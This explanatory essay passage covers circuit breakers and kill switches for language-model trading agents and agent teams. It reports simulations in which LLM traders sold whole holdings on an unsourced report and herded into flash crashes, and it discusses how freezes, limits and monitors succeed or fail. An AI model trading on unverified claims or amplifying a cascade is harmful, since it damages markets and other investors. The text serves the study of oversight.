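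Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, tested circuit breakers against language-model traders. They first asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash how they would trade a holding of 300 shares in 108 market situations. They asked each model about each situation three times.

Some situations included an unsourced report that the company was under investigation. DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time the report appeared, and Luna sold 77 percent of the time. When the models sold, they nearly always sold the whole holding. Without the report, Luna never traded. DeepSeek usually sold after a large price fall if its position was already losing money, while Gemini sometimes bought after a fall and sometimes sold.

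Wang and Saxena then simulated a market in which agents followed these measured probabilities. The asset was always worth $100. Each agent made a decision every four minutes, which is about how long one published trading system takes to reason, and the agents' decision times were staggered. Other traders bought 80 shares a second for every dollar the price was below $100. If a program sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second, the price should therefore settle about $2.50 below value. In the simulation, it fell by 2.6 percent.

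A fall of at least 5 percent counted as a flash crash. After a false report, 100 DeepSeek agents caused a flash crash in 2 percent of runs, 150 agents in 30 percent and 200 agents in 92 percent. With 300 or more agents, a flash crash occurred in every run, whichever model the agents used. Two hundred agents together owned only half as many shares as the selling program sold, but each agent sold all its shares in one order, and all the orders arrived within four minutes.

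If the model sold on falling prices, a crash could happen without a false report. With 300 DeepSeek agents in the market, the ordinary selling program caused a flash crash in 94 percent of runs. With 400 DeepSeek agents, a larger shock, the size of the 2010 crash, caused prices to fall 17.3 percent instead of 9.2 percent. Automated reactions caused 47 percent of that fall, equivalent to a loop gain of about 0.47. Luna's agents did not trade on prices alone and made neither shock worse.

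These numbers are for a thinly traded share. In a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents caused a crash in every run after the false report. That is about 1 percent of the agent-run accounts at the brokerage Robinhood as of September 2026, but they would all have to hold the same share and follow the same model's decisions.

### Which controls stopped it?

The next table gives the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

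| Control | False report | Selling program | Crash that began elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents, no controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange's single-share pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Second source needed for news | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Loss and position limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Automatic freeze on agents' orders | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
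| Freeze and limits together | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The exchange's pause never triggered in 300 runs with the false report, across all three models. Its moving baseline worked poorly because the selling was spread over four minutes, so the five-minute average fell along with the price. The pause helped in the larger crash, where it triggered about twice per run.

The automatic freeze stops the agents' new orders for ten minutes when the price falls by more than three times its usual variation within one minute. It follows a fixed rule, so it doesn't wait for the language model. Making the models faster instead worsened the largest crash, which deepened to 35.9 percent when the agents decided every minute rather than every four, because they sold into the fall sooner.

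The loss limit stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3 percent of a full position, but leaves it holding its shares. When a stop-loss that sells the shares replaced this limit, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs, because each round of sales pushed more agents past their limits. The joint exit of the copy-trading followers is the same effect on a smaller scale.

Requiring a second source stopped the false report completely but had no effect on shocks that began with prices. When the requirement applied to only a random half of 400 agents, the market crashed in at least 88 percent of runs, but it crashed in none when the freeze and loss limits were also in place.

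The tests also covered the previous section's remedies. Mixing the three models made almost no difference after the false report, since all of them sold on it. Staggering helped more. When each agent ran on its own cycle of one to ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash in only 13 percent of runs, but 600 still did so in 97 percent. When sales were split into four smaller orders, 200 agents caused no crashes, but 400 caused one every time. Staggered cycles and split orders raised the number of agents it took to cause a crash, whereas the freeze and limits kept the price within about one percentage point of the agent-free result in all 15 variations of the market.

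The freeze also caused false alarms. In an hour with no shock, it stopped 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times, because the Gemini agents traded more. A looser threshold of five times the usual variation cut these figures to 0.2 and 1.5.

The results probably overstate the benefit of the freeze for another reason. The simulated market always has traders who know the asset is worth $100 and buy when it is cheaper, so stopping the agents removes sellers and leaves these buyers in place. In a market where agents also did much of the buying, a freeze could remove both. Nobody in the simulation trades on borrowed money, so an agent that stops trading can wait. If an agent had borrowed to trade, its lender might sell its shares anyway.

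The law already requires safeguards for conventional trading programs. US brokers must block orders above preset credit or capital limits, and European firms that trade by algorithm must have a kill switch that can cancel their unexecuted orders. Wang and Saxena examined 15 academic designs for language-model traders, and none described a way to interrupt trading without waiting for the model. None of the seven with released code enforced a loss or position limit outside the model. These designs are research prototypes with no connection to a broker, but people who build trading products copy them.

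### What the Bank of England has said

A circuit breaker trips at a set threshold and usually restarts on a schedule, whereas a person decides when to use a kill switch. The switch stops an agent or a firm's programs until someone turns them back on.

The Bank of England has become more concerned about trading agents over the past year. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, an external member of its Financial Policy Committee, told Parliament that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets. *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*, from Commons, reports that he named herding as a possible risk and said the Bank's job was to monitor how the technology spread. By April 2026, the Bank's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* was warning that risks were likely to increase, "potentially rapidly". Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial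 system* (2026) adds that the Bank planned to test herding that could deepen a sell-off, and that it rejected a parliamentary committee's accusation that it was waiting to see what happened.

Sarah Breeden, the deputy governor for financial stability, went further in a speech that June, *Agents of change*. Breeden (2026) said that trading firms still mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. She asked whether markets need guardrails "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches" that could limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. The Bank is studying this with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements, using simulations to find which features of agents lead to herding. She also raised the possibility of building public policy goals into agents' objectives.

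Seers (2026) described Breeden's speech as a potential shift, because the Bank had insisted for years that its existing rules were enough. Breeden said those rules were not written with autonomous agents in mind, and that having a person approve every action was unlikely to be realistic. She did not announce a kill switch. Her remarks, which asked what to prepare for, are compatible with Hall's 2025 description of the risk.

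Like Wang and Saxena's freeze, a market-wide kill switch might leave too few buyers. It would also have to identify which orders come from AI agents, and exchanges don't necessarily know. *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, suggests registering agents and cutting off their access to payment networks if they misbehave. That could stop a single agent from spending money, but it looks too slow for a four-minute crash. Many firms may not yet have the simpler kind of switch. Wang and Saxena cite a survey by the information company Wolters Kluwer in which 72 percent of US banks lacked kill switches for AI models or procedures for reporting their failures.

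### Breakers for teams without a price

A team of agents that writes software or answers customers has no price that falls when things go wrong, so a designer has to find something else to measure.

An agent's activity is the easiest thing to limit. A cap on how many messages it can send, or how many files it can change in an hour, is simple to enforce outside the model. Wang and Saxena recommend rate limits on agents' tools and a second approval for large or urgent orders, but they did not test either in their simulation.

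Slowing messages down may only delay the spread of an error. In the codeword experiment by Xie and colleagues, five agents that all read one another had a spreading term, βρ(A), of 1.48 and a dropping rate of 0.025. If the spreading term falls in proportion to the number of messages and the dropping rate stays the same, traffic would have to fall to about a sixtieth of its original level before the codeword died out. A rate limit is more useful if somebody uses the extra time to look for errors, which also raises the dropping rate.

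Sudden agreement among agents is comparable to the falling price that triggers a trading halt. Suppose ten agents answer privately and split six to four, then all agree after reading one another's messages. The agreement may be justified if one of them has opened a new document in the meantime. If none has, a program could pause the team and send the question to a person or to an agent that hasn't read the discussion.

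A breaker like this would respond to copying but would miss monoculture, because agents with the same design may agree on a wrong answer from the start. It would also need a baseline for normal agreement, since agents should agree quickly on easy questions. The false alarms in Wang and Saxena's calm markets suggest that the breaker's accuracy depends heavily on this baseline. I know of no reason to expect a threshold that works for contract reviews to work for software.

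Wang and Saxena propose isolating one suspect agent without shutting down the rest. In a team with a central manager, stopping a worker disrupts little, but the whole team stops if the manager does. An error that began with the manager has usually reached the workers already, so isolating the manager alone would come too late.

Restarting agents is harder than restarting a market, where an auction can set a new price from fresh orders. In the contract example, pausing the agents would leave "notice period: 30 days" in the shared notes, and they would read it again as soon as they resumed. Wang and Saxena also propose saving the state of the system when it stops, replaying the day with clean data to find what went wrong, and isolating doubtful memories until someone has checked them.

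Software engineers have a tested pattern for part of this. arc42's *Circuit breaker* describes a program that stops sending requests to a failing service, waits, and then lets a few test requests through. Normal traffic resumes if they succeed; otherwise the program blocks requests again. A team of agents could restart in the same way, with one agent going first and the others following at different times. But the pattern relies on failures being visible. A broken service returns an error or nothing, while an agent that has accepted a false claim still returns a fluent answer, so the test requests would have to be questions with known answers.
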